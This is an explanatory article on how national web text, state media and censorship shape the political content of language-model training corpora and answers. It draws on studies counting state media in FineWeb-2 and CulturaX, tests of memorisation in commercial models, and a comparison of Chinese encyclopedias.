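# How national web text carries political and moral content into language models

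## What is a national web corpus, and how does it reach a model?

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, piece by piece, in a very large collection of writing, much of it from the public web. A national web corpus is the web text available for training in a language, such as Hungarian or Vietnamese, that is written mostly in one country or region. Each country's web has its own owners, forums, censors and moderation rules, which shape the corpus and may therefore shape the political and moral answers a model gives in that language.

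Chatbots sometimes answer the same question differently in different languages. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, asked Vibe, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, whether millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. In English, Vibe replied that there was "no credible, widely reported evidence" of such a petition. In Mandarin, it replied that millions had signed, and it cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so the Mandarin reply may rest on a page Vibe had just looked up rather than on its training text. Training text can also slant an answer, but then there is usually no citation to show the source.

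### From web page to corpus

An article on a Hungarian newspaper's website reaches most open training corpora through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit foundation has collected since 2008. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, July 2026), describes how the archive grows. Each month the foundation draws a roughly random sample of addresses from a much larger database, which its engineers assembled over a decade from a defunct search engine, site maps and crawls of known sites. A program then tries to fetch the page at each address, without following the links on it. So the article enters the archive only if its address is in the database, is drawn in a monthly sample, and still leads to an open page when the program tries to fetch it. By February 2024 the archive held text from more than 250 billion pages.

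English makes up a much larger share of the archive than of the world's speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) puts English at 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers. Arabic has 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers, and Chinese has 5.6% of pages and 14.3% of speakers, while German is over-represented, with 5.7% of pages and 1.6% of speakers. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) estimates similar shares of the archive for English (45%) and Chinese (5%) from the language tags in its records.

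Raw crawl text is full of menus, spam and repeated pages, so research groups publish cleaned versions. Google Research released mC4 in 2021, with 101 languages from 71 monthly crawls. OSCAR, a project of French and German research institutions, has published several releases since 2019 and covers more than 160 languages. *CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) merged mC4 with four OSCAR releases, 13.5 billion documents in all, and cleaned the result down to 27 terabytes, or 6.3 trillion tokens, in 167 languages. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) covered many more languages. Its corpus, FineWeb-2, draws on 96 crawls from between the summer of 2013 and April 2024, and contains 5 billion documents (20 terabytes) in 1,868 combinations of language and script. It leaves out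 English, which has a companion corpus named FineWeb.

Penedo and colleagues published each step of their method, so we can trace what happens to the Hungarian article after the crawl. Software first drops pages from blocklisted adult sites and extracts the running text from the rest. About 40% of the documents are in English and go to FineWeb; the other 60% are the starting material for FineWeb-2. A classifier then gives each document one of about 1,880 language labels and a confidence score. Text in a language that has no label either drops out or gets another language's label. The classifier mixes up closely related languages, so each language has its own minimum confidence score, set one standard deviation below the median for that language but kept between 0.3 and 0.9.

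The next step is deduplication, the removal of near-identical documents. It affects political text because newspapers often reprint agency reports and official statements. The method, MinHash, compares documents by their five-word sequences. If *s* is the fraction of two documents' distinct sequences that appear in both, the chance of a match under FineWeb-2's settings, which use 14 groups of 8 hash values, is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That is about 92% for *s* = 0.8 and about 5% for *s* = 0.5. Deduplication therefore reduces a statement that a thousand sites reprint whole to one or a few copies, but it keeps nearly all of a thousand longer articles that each quote the statement.

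The remaining documents go through quality filters, which check features such as repeated words, line endings and whether a few very common words appear. None of these rules concerns politics, but they can still favour some kinds of site over others. Penedo and colleagues then restore some of the repetition that deduplication removed. They recorded how many copies each surviving document originally had, and they repeat documents up to ten times, giving the most weight to the copy counts at which the filters removed least. In most languages they checked, these were documents with some copies but not a huge number. A moderately syndicated article can therefore regain part of the weight it lost to deduplication.

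### From corpus to model

Whoever trains a model then decides how much of each language to use. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model of that name, describes one method. For 20 languages with plenty of text, including Hungarian and Vietnamese, the builders kept only the 10% or 33% of FineWeb-2 documents with the highest quality scores. For all other languages, they sampled documents at random. This step therefore removed at least two thirds of the Hungarian documents that remained after the earlier steps. The mixtures used to train commercial models are mostly secret, and it is unclear how closely they resemble the open corpora.

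Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to make each token in this mixture more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole corpus. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true, who wrote it, or why. A sentence that occurs in ten thousand documents enters the sum ten thousand times, so volume can matter even when no reader would find the text persuasive.

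Training on web text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by teaching it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and adopt a manner. Developers can change a political answer at this stage without changing the web text. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) describes a case that would be hard to predict from the web text alone. The researchers asked Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether negative opinion abroad poses a risk to China's national security. Qwen openly discussed how the state manages opinion when asked in Chinese and Danish, but repeatedly gave the official line in English. Post-training with foreign users in mind is one possible explanation, but a single question cannot establish it.

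Pretraining a large model from scratch is too expensive for most research groups. To test the effect of a particular kind of text, they usually take a pretrained model and train it further on additional raw documents, a method called continued pretraining. It is a reasonable substitute for pretraining from scratch, but the added text comes last, and models tend to retain recent material better than old.

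### Language and country

The corpora described so far sort documents by language, which does not identify a country. The Spanish part of FineWeb-2, with 441 million documents, mixes pages from Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Cuba and many other countries with different governments and press laws. Standard Arabic, with 62 million, is the written language of some twenty states. Any one government would find it hard to dominate the text in either language. Vietnamese has 61 million documents and Hungarian 50 million, nearly as many as Arabic, but most speakers of each language live under a single government.

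Waight and colleagues use this difference to choose countries for their cross-country comparison. They include only language-exclusive countries, those with at least 70% of the world's speakers of their language. The language also had to be an official one, appear in Common Crawl, and pass a test of machine translation into it and back. Thirty-seven countries qualified, including Hungary and Vietnam, but also Brazil (for Portuguese) and Pakistan (for Urdu). The rule is sensible, though counting pages would be better than counting speakers. Emigrants may write a larger share of a language's web text than their share of its speakers. Foreign governments also publish in the language. Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, both under the US Agency for Global Media, exist largely to publish in the languages of other countries.

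Counting pages by country requires assigning each site to a country. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, infers the country separately from the language. It uses national domain endings such as .hu to place 32,261 of its 103,052 registered domains, and contact pages, reference lists and Wikidata, a public database, to place others. Most studies of training text instead treat language as a proxy for country.

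In a low-resource language, one with little text available for training, a single institution can supply much of the corpus. A newspaper site with 100,000 documents in FineWeb-2 would account for 0.02% of the Spanish documents but more than 14% of the Tajik documents, which total about 688,000. Religious publishers are the extreme case. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of their 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, chiefly Bible sites. This is partly an artefact, because the language classifier often had only Bible text to train on for small languages. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) report in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that in several low-resource languages, a substantial part of all web text comes from the state media of one or a few states, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences.

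### How content crosses between languages

A multilingual model uses one set of parameters for all its languages, but the language of a question still affects the answer because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After a question in Hungarian, the most likely continuation resembles the text that followed similar Hungarian words in training, and that text came from Hungarian pages. Waight and colleagues write that responses tend to draw more heavily on training data in the language of the prompt. They cite earlier research that found regions of a model's parameters specific to particular language families. They also cite work that found a model's factual answers agree more closely between two languages when the languages share more vocabulary.

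A model's vocabulary is a single list of tokens that it uses for every language. The list in Penedo and colleagues' test models has about 250,000 entries. Languages with similar scripts share many tokens. Japanese, for example, shares many characters with Chinese. If training on Chinese text changes how a model handles a shared character, it also changes how the model handles that character in Japanese. Waight and colleagues saw a pattern of this kind after they trained a model further on Chinese news. Its answers shifted most in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. They also shifted in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which in that order share fewer and fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. These languages differ from it in other ways too, so the ordering supports the explanation without proving it. English answers also shifted, which token overlap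 does not easily explain.

English may itself carry content between languages. Models seem to pass through something like English internally while they work in another language, because so much of their training text is English. Waight and colleagues take this from earlier studies of how models compute. If this is right, content from English pages can appear in a Hungarian answer, particularly on subjects that the Hungarian web covers thinly. Some content also moves between languages before training begins, because governments run English-language outlets for readers abroad and foreign newspapers quote official statements in translation.

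Researchers often ask a model the same question in two languages and compare the answers for favourability, meaning how positively each portrays a government. This comparison can measure only the part of a national web's influence that stays in its own language, because any influence that has leaked into the English answer is missing from the difference.

### Publication, removal and permission

Governments and companies can alter a national web corpus by publishing a lot of text, by removing what others publish, or by controlling which pages crawlers may collect.

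Institutions that do not need to sell their text can more easily publish in volume. Waight and colleagues observe that state outlets have escaped much of the financial pressure on independent newspapers and often have no paywall. They also expect text to have more influence when its key phrases stay the same across documents, because a model learns consistent wording easily. State news agencies tend to repeat phrases in this way, and other sites copy their text.

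Some text never enters a national web corpus because censors delete pages or block whole sites, platforms moderate posts, and writers who expect trouble leave things unwritten. The timing of a deletion matters because a page that censors delete within hours will probably never reach Common Crawl, whereas one that stays up long enough for a monthly crawl can remain in the archive, and in later corpora, for years after it disappears from the live web.

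Crawler permission is a newer influence on a corpus, and it can change the mix of text without any government action. A site can tell crawlers to stay away through a small public file, or put its articles behind a paywall. Some publishers have also sued, including *The New York Times*, which wants to stop AI companies from using its articles without payment. Li and colleagues tracked state media in the English crawls year by year and found that pages from editorially independent outlets, such as public broadcasters, fell several-fold from late 2024. Pages from government-controlled outlets changed far less. They think the likely cause is publishers opting out. When some outlets opt out, those that stay open make up a larger share of the training text.

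None of this requires an intention to influence AI. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the team behind the *Nature* study, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to do so in the past, but predicts that they will try. The means also differ in how easily researchers can detect them. Researchers can count published text, and they can see a publisher's withdrawal as a drop between one crawl and the next. Deleted or unwritten text leaves no such trace in the corpus, so estimating its effect requires an outside record of what was once there, or of what people would have written.

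## How much state media is in the training text?

Two teams have counted state media in open training corpora, and their figures for Chinese differ by a factor of eight. They used different corpora and, more importantly, counted different things. Li and colleagues classified pages by who runs the website and found that state media supply 0.2% of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues searched for pages that share long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or circulated, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese pages. The training text of commercial models is secret, so the evidence for them is indirect and comes from tests of what the models can recite.

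### Counting by outlet

Li and colleagues took their outlets from State Media Monitor, the Media and Journalism Research Center's database of state and public media. The monitor's 2024 overview, which appears on the South African Press Council's site as *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024), covers 601 organisations in 170 countries. Together, these organisations own nearly 7,000 channels, newspapers, news agencies and portals. Dragomir (2022) explains in *A Typology* that the criteria for assessing each organisation are funding, ownership and governance, and editorial autonomy.

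The resulting scale has seven levels, from most to least controlled: State Controlled, Captured Public, Captured Private, Independent State Funded and Managed, Independent State Funded, Independent State Managed, and Independent Public. The authorities control a captured outlet's coverage but lack full control of its funding or ownership. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Matrix* justifies the fine scale by pointing to the many kinds of outlet between a propaganda channel and an independent public broadcaster.

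Li and colleagues merge the first three levels into "controlled" and the last four into "independent". They divide outlets by editorial control, so a broadcaster that the state funds and manages still counts as independent if its newsroom makes its own decisions. Two labels make broad trends easier to see, but they group very different outlets together. Xinhua, Al Jazeera and Voice of America are all "controlled", so the controlled share of a corpus is a poor measure of how much propaganda it contains.

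The monitor lists media organisations, so the team had to find their web addresses. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to suggest an address for each channel or newspaper, then checked the suggestions by hand and searched for the right address when one was wrong. This gave 1,183 distinct addresses for 640 organisations in 173 countries. They then extracted every page from these domains in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages). After dropping countries and languages with very few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

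Many of these articles are copies. English FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus repeatedly. Counting each web address once reduces the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million, but the other languages only from 39 million to 37 million. The larger total is the right one for an audit of training text, because training on the whole corpus includes every copy, an average of almost four for each English state media article.

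Much of the text has little to do with politics. The samples that Li and colleagues print include an Azerbaijani news agency's piece on natural honey, a Qatari newspaper's report on English cup football and a South African item about a forthcoming Afrobeats album. The counts also leave out broadcasters that publish little on the web, so India's state media, which are mainly radio and television, are underrepresented.

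### Large shares in small languages

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some small languages than in Russian or Chinese. The table gives a selection from Li and colleagues. Its last column shows the share of state media text that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled outlets' part of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
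| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Hungarian | 50 million | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| Vietnamese | 61 million | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
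| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure is striking, but it amounts to only about 30,000 pages, against about seven million in Russian.

A high share of state media does not imply government control. In Norwegian Nynorsk (the smaller of Norway's two written standards), Māori and Scottish Gaelic, every state media page comes from an independent outlet. Such text is unlikely to affect a model the way a government's official line would. The total share therefore has to be read alongside the type of outlet. State media make up 6.4% in Scottish Gaelic, and the totals for Belarusian and Nynorsk are nearly equal, at 7.8% and 7.7%, although their state media differ in independence.

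For some languages, the share of pages from controlled outlets is uncertain because many state media pages are unlabeled. In Belarusian, 59.9% of state media pages come from controlled outlets and 1.6% from independent ones, while more than a third are unlabeled. Controlled outlets therefore supply between 4.7% and 7.7% of all Belarusian pages. In Uyghur the range is wider, from 10.4% to 17.8%.

State media in a language may also come from outside the countries where it is mainly spoken. Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, has about 40,000 state media pages in the corpus, but Nigeria's own state media supply at most 323 of them, because that is their total for all languages other than English. Almost all the Hausa pages come from independent outlets, so the Hausa services of European public broadcasters are a likely source. Swahili looks similar, with about 57,000 state media pages,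 of which the state media of Kenya and Tanzania together supply at most about 2,500.

State media in Belarus have 852,000 pages in FineWeb-2, but the corpus contains only about 164,000 state media pages in Belarusian from any country. Most of the pages from Belarus must therefore be in another language, presumably Russian. An audit by language would count them as part of the Russian-language web.

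All these percentages are shares of all pages in a language, including shops, recipes and sports results. A model's answer to a question about a president probably depends more on pages that mention the president than on the rest. Li and colleagues say state media's share of news pages would be a better comparison, but they did not calculate it.

### The English trend

English FineWeb sorts its pages by crawl, so researchers can track state media over time. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in the first crawl, from 2013, and 93% in the last, from mid-2025. State media as a whole stayed below 1% of English pages, rising from 0.36% in 2013 to about 0.6% in early 2017 and falling to 0.19% by 2025.

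Multiplying the two series gives controlled outlets roughly 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025, after a peak of nearly 0.4% in 2017. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. A model trained on the latest crawl would thus get about the same share of its pages from controlled outlets as one trained on the first, but only about a twentieth of the share from independent outlets.

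The controlled share rose in two steps. In the first, in autumn 2016, the share jumped from 36% in one crawl to 60% in the next, about a month later. The number of controlled pages more than doubled, while independent pages held steady. The jump seems better explained by a change in the addresses that Common Crawl visited, since governments are unlikely to have doubled their English output in a month. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may affect their trends.

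The second step came with the recent fall in pages from independent outlets. The controlled share was about 70% at the end of 2023, about 80% for most of 2024, and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues infer that publishers opted out of crawling from the page counts, not from the sites' instructions to crawlers. Still, their explanation fits the pattern, because a general reduction in news crawling should have cut the controlled pages just as sharply.

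A few organisations could have caused most of this fall. More than half of the independent English pages in the dataset come from Australia, Britain and Canada, where large public broadcasters dominate. If two or three of them changed their rules for crawlers, the trend for all of English would shift. The trend is therefore weak evidence of how much the world's independent broadcasters are publishing.

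Li and colleagues apply the monitor's 2025 labels to every year. This ensures that relabelling cannot create a trend, but some outlets had a different status when they published the older pages. The most important case is the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, which the monitor moved from independent to controlled in 2025. It accounts for about nine million English pages, more than all of Russia's state media. With 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. Both figures are lower than with the 2025 labels, but the increase is almost as large.

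### Counting by wording

Searching by outlet misses official text that other websites copy, so Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself. They combined two sets of articles that they could trace to the Chinese state. The first was 530,694 articles from Party and commercial newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department. The team calls both sets state-coordinated media.

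They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. The comparison uses sequences of five consecutive words. A sentence of seven words contains three of them: words one to five, two to six, and three to seven. For each document, the method counts how often every sequence occurs, and then it calculates the cosine similarity of the two sets of counts:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

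Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence *i* occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if their counts are proportional. If no sequence repeats within a document, the formula reduces to the number of shared sequences divided by √(*m* × *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sequences in each document.

Suppose a web page of 404 words copies a 44-word passage from a scripted article of 104 words. The page has 400 sequences, the article has 100, and the passage has 40, so the similarity is 40 / √(100 × 400) = 0.2, the threshold at which Waight and colleagues count a match. A page of 2,504 words that reprints the whole article has the same similarity, 100 / √(100 × 2,500) = 0.2. A complete reprint on any longer page would not be counted.

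The team chose the threshold after two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether the overlap came from one document copying the other or both copying a common source. For pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of cases and the other in 94.8%. The figures were higher for more similar pairs. Most matches just above the threshold therefore reflect copying, though some are probably coincidences of phrasing.

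The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX. Waight and colleagues also sorted the documents by keyword and found much higher rates for politics. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The rate was highest for plenums of the party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. For subjects where a political slant would show, these keyword rates describe a model's training text better than any overall share does.

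State-coordinated media are only part of what the Chinese state publishes. As a check, the team compared a 5% sample of CulturaX with more than seven million web articles from Xinhua and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the main evening news on state television. The match rate was higher than for scripted and app articles, as expected, because this collection is much larger and also covers sport and weather.

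Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's domain. This overstates the gap, because the 1.64% counts documents by their wording, while the Wikipedia figure counts them by web address and so misses Wikipedia text copied to other sites. For a fairer comparison, they also ran the same matching procedure on 745,640 Wikipedia articles, a collection of similar size, and found that 0.13% of CulturaX documents matched. By this measure, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

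### Why the Chinese figures differ

Most of the matching text is on sites that a list of state outlets would not include. Waight and colleagues searched the documents' web addresses for the government domain gov.cn and for the sites of 3,383 Chinese news outlets. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from these sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the list of outlets is incomplete. But the matches are spread so widely that the ten domains with the most matches hold less than 1% of the total. Those ten include a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a fiction-reading site, along with Xinhua and the central government's portal.

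If 12.2% of the 1.64% are on known government or news sites, they make up 0.2% of Chinese documents, the same share that Li and colleagues report. The agreement is partly luck. The first figure includes only pages with state-coordinated passages, while Li and colleagues include everything a state outlet publishes, even football reports. Their list consists of media organisations, so it leaves out ordinary government sites, although addresses on gov.cn and the court site chinacourt.org alone make up 1.65% of Chinese CulturaX.

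Chinese-language state media also includes outlets outside mainland China. A quarter of its pages in FineWeb-2 come from independent outlets, and the dataset has no independent outlets from the mainland. Mainland state media have 419,000 pages in FineWeb-2 across all languages other than English. Even if all of them were in Chinese, they would make up less than 0.07% of the Chinese text. The audit by outlet therefore finds very little Chinese text from mainland state media, even though the audit by wording finds millions of Chinese documents with official phrasing.

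The corpora differ too. FineWeb-2 has more than three times as many Chinese documents as CulturaX and uses different filters. Nobody has run both methods on the same corpus, so no one can say how much of the gap comes from the corpora and how much from the methods.

The count by wording seems more useful for judging what a model learns, because a model trained to predict text can learn a phrase from any page where it appears. But a matching page isn't necessarily state media. In the human check, the most common finding was that a matched pair had no shared subject because the web page mixed unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think some matches come from crawls of outlets that must carry official scripts, but that more probably come from the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet. A company page that repeats a few sentences from a party congress could count as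 a match, whatever else it contains. Removing state outlets from a corpus would therefore leave most of the wording in place.

No one has made a comparable count for other countries, so we don't know whether official Hungarian or Vietnamese text spreads in the same way. Such a count requires a large collection of articles that researchers can trace to government scripts, and researchers had already spent years assembling one for China.

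### What closed models can recite

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for signs of memorisation. If a model can complete a distinctive passage nearly word for word, the passage was probably in its training data. Models memorise only a little of their training text. Earlier research that the team cites put the figure at about 1% for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Larger models memorise more, and all models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in training.

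A random sentence from a Chinese newspaper would therefore be a poor test, so the team looked for phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They found 1,000, each 20 words long, using lasso regression, a statistical method that picks out the few features that best separate two groups. They chose another 1,000 typical of the rest of Chinese CulturaX. They then gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

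The comparison uses edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a score between 0 and 1. Turning "party" into "parts" takes one change in five characters, so the score is 0.2. Waight and colleagues count a phrase as memorised if the score is below 0.4, a limit they checked against human judgements. This limit is fairly generous, since more than a third of the characters may differ.

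The test covered five models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Excluding refusals, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, rates at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases they completed were standard disclaimers, such as the notice that a site does not endorse an article it has reprinted. Such notices appear all over the Chinese web, so the ordinary phrases are a demanding comparison. One state-coordinated phrase that a model completed perfectly was a chain of party slogans about Xi Jinping Thought.

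Official Chinese, with its chains of slogans, may be so formulaic that a model can guess the end of a phrase without having memorised it. The team checked this with Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the possible continuations have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It is zero when only one continuation is possible, and it grows as more become likely. The state-coordinated phrases had higher entropy than the ordinary ones, so on this estimate they should have been harder to guess.

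A second objection is that the models may have learned the slogans from pages that repeat official language, without ever seeing the news articles. Waight and colleagues therefore tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. Together, the five models completed 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus completed 26 of those.

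Several of these completions come from Xi Jinping's messages of condolence, for example after the 2020 explosion in Beirut. These messages follow a template that a model could imitate. GPT-4o's completion of a report on a Chinese interest rate cut in May 2015 is stronger evidence because it gives both new rates correctly, although many other articles must have reported the same numbers. The team presents the test as proof that such texts are in the training data, not as an estimate of how many there are.

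*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, describes a repeat of the 20-word test with ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-Max. Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, reports that these models memorise state-coordinated phrases at much higher rates than the older models did. As before, the rates are at least as high as those for ordinary web text.

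Changes in the test may explain part of the increase. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the older ones were limited to 64. All answers, old and new, are now scored on the best match anywhere in the answer, not only at its beginning, but a longer answer has more places for a match. Model size also matters, since a larger model would memorise more from the same corpus. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that developers have added more state media.

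These rates also don't measure how much state media text is in the training data. A model that completes 8% of the phrases did not necessarily have 8% state media in its Chinese training data. The researchers chose phrases that were likely to be memorized, and the rate depends on how often each phrase occurred, how large the model is, how thoroughly the developer removed duplicates, and how readily the model refuses. A developer who removed most duplicates could have thousands of state media articles in the corpus and still see few completions, while a few slogans that appear on many pages could produce a high rate. Failure to complete a phrase is weak evidence that the phrase was absent, since models can't reproduce most of their training text.

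### Two descriptions of Crimea

The amount of state media matters partly because outlets describe the same events differently. Li and colleagues examined these differences in coverage of Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. They compared 246,984 articles from controlled Russian outlets with 22,017 from controlled Ukrainian ones. They instructed language models to extract individual statements of fact and discard opinion and commentary, then used software to group the statements by topic.

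In English, there are 215,984 articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 50 to 1. RT, TASS and Sputnik supply most of the Russian articles, and one agency, Ukrinform, supplies nearly all the Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supply between 95% and 99% of the statements. Ukrainian outlets have a larger share on two subjects, supplying 21.2% of the statements about the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars, and 17.6% of those about the November 2018 naval clash in the Kerch Strait.

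Russian and Ukrainian articles differ in wording even after opinion is removed. In a Russian article, Crimea "rejoined Russia", while in a Ukrainian one Russia "annexed" it. Russian outlets report that the Ukrainian boats in the Kerch Strait crossed the Russian border illegally. Ukrainian outlets report that Russian ships fired on the boats and seized them on their way from Odesa to Mariupol. Both sides agree that Russia captured the vessels and more than 20 sailors. Russian outlets give construction milestones and technical details for the bridge that Russia built across the strait, while Ukrainian ones mention the "illegally-annexed" land at its far end.

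To find the most characteristic differences, the team prepared 19 yes-or-no questions about the English articles. For each article, an algorithm repeatedly selected the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about whether the source was Russian or Ukrainian. The uncertainty is again entropy, which is 1 bit when the two countries are equally likely and falls to about 0.47 bits once an answer makes one of them 90% likely. The question selected most often, in 93.9% of cases, was whether the article describes Crimea as part of Russia.

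Coverage is more balanced in the two countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones, but each side concentrates on its own subjects. Russian outlets supply 96% of the statements about the bridge and 64.6% of those about the 2014 referendum. Ukrainian outlets supply 68.1% of those about the Mejlis and 64.7% of those about the canal that once carried water to the peninsula. On the referendum, Russian articles give the official result of almost 97% for joining Russia, while Ukrainian articles describe a breach of international law. The Ukrainian articles come almost entirely from two official newspapers. The comparison leaves out the independent outlets that supply about three quarters of Ukraine's state media pages in languages other than English. It therefore shows much more about how the two governments' own publications differ than about the rest of the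 Ukrainian web.

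## What do censorship and moderation remove from a language's web?

A government can slant a national web corpus without publishing anything, because deleting some of the text changes what a model learns from the rest. Suppose a language's web has 100 sentences about street protests: 60 explain what the protesters want and 40 describe disorder. If censors delete 50 of the explanations, 50 sentences remain, and the share describing disorder rises from 40% to 80%. A model trained on the remaining text learns that a mention of protest is usually followed by talk of disorder.

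If the censors delete all 100 sentences, the model learns nothing about protests from that language. Its answers may then contain little information, be guesses, or draw on what it learned in other languages. Pan and Xu (2026) write in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of censorship have left little Chinese text on some subjects, such as protests, which leaves gaps in what models learn.

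### How text goes missing

Blocking stops people in a country from reaching a website, but a crawler elsewhere can still collect the pages. Chinese Wikipedia is in Common Crawl even though China has blocked the whole site since May 2015. In the long run, though, blocking reduces the amount of text because the site loses readers and writers. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, cite an estimate that the 2015 block reduced Chinese Wikipedia's page views by about three million a day. They also cite a study of an earlier block, in 2005, after which even contributors outside the mainland wrote less because they had fewer readers.

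Pre-publication review keeps a text off the web, so no crawler can find it. A page deleted after posting may already be in an archive. A real-name rule removes text indirectly, because writers who know that the authorities can identify them are more likely to censor themselves.

China is the best-studied case, but many governments restrict the web. *Censorship Chokepoints*, a 2025 survey of internet censorship, covers Iran's restrictions on political news and Spain's restrictions during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum.

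### Two Chinese encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts wrote the founding study of how censored text affects language software. They compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, the online encyclopedia of the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu reviews edits before publishing them and makes editors register their real names, while Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and lets editors stay anonymous. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders and the military, Baidu's rules allow only government outlets, like Xinhua and the *People's Daily*, as sources.

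Baike had no article on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an article on Wu'erkaixi, a student leader of those protests, the site returned an error. Yet Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive to developers of Chinese-language software.

The study uses word embeddings, which predate today's chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, here 300, which we can picture as an arrow. Words that occur in similar contexts have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine, which Waight and colleagues used to compare documents, here measures how closely the directions of two arrows match, from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite).

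Another research group had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts gave each word of interest, *t*, a score:

score(*t*) = average cosine of *t* with positive words − average cosine of *t* with negative words

Suppose "democracy" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with positive words and 0.20 with negative words in the first embedding, and 0.25 and 0.30 in the second. The scores, positive minus negative, are 0.10 and −0.05, so the word has more negative associations in the second embedding.

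Yang and Roberts used two lists of positive and negative words. One follows Communist Party propaganda, in which words for stability and prosperity are positive and words for chaos and decline are negative. The other comes from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

The target words fall into eight categories: freedom and equal rights, elections, collective action such as protests and petitions, repression and surveillance, the Party, historical events that involved it, people it praises and people it denounces. For most categories, three Chinese speakers agreed on one representative word, and the team then selected related words from the 50 nearest to it in each embedding. This limited the influence of the researchers' expectations on the list. A word also had to occur in both embeddings, so the comparison would have excluded any word that censorship had completely removed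 from Baike.

As a benchmark, the team ran the same comparison between Wikipedia and text published from 1947 to 2016 in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. The table splits the eight categories into ten rows, as the study does. Each effect size is the difference between the two corpora's average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number means the words have less favourable associations than in Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

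| Category | Predicted sign | Baike, propaganda words | Baike, general words | *People's Daily*, propaganda words | *People's Daily*, general words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
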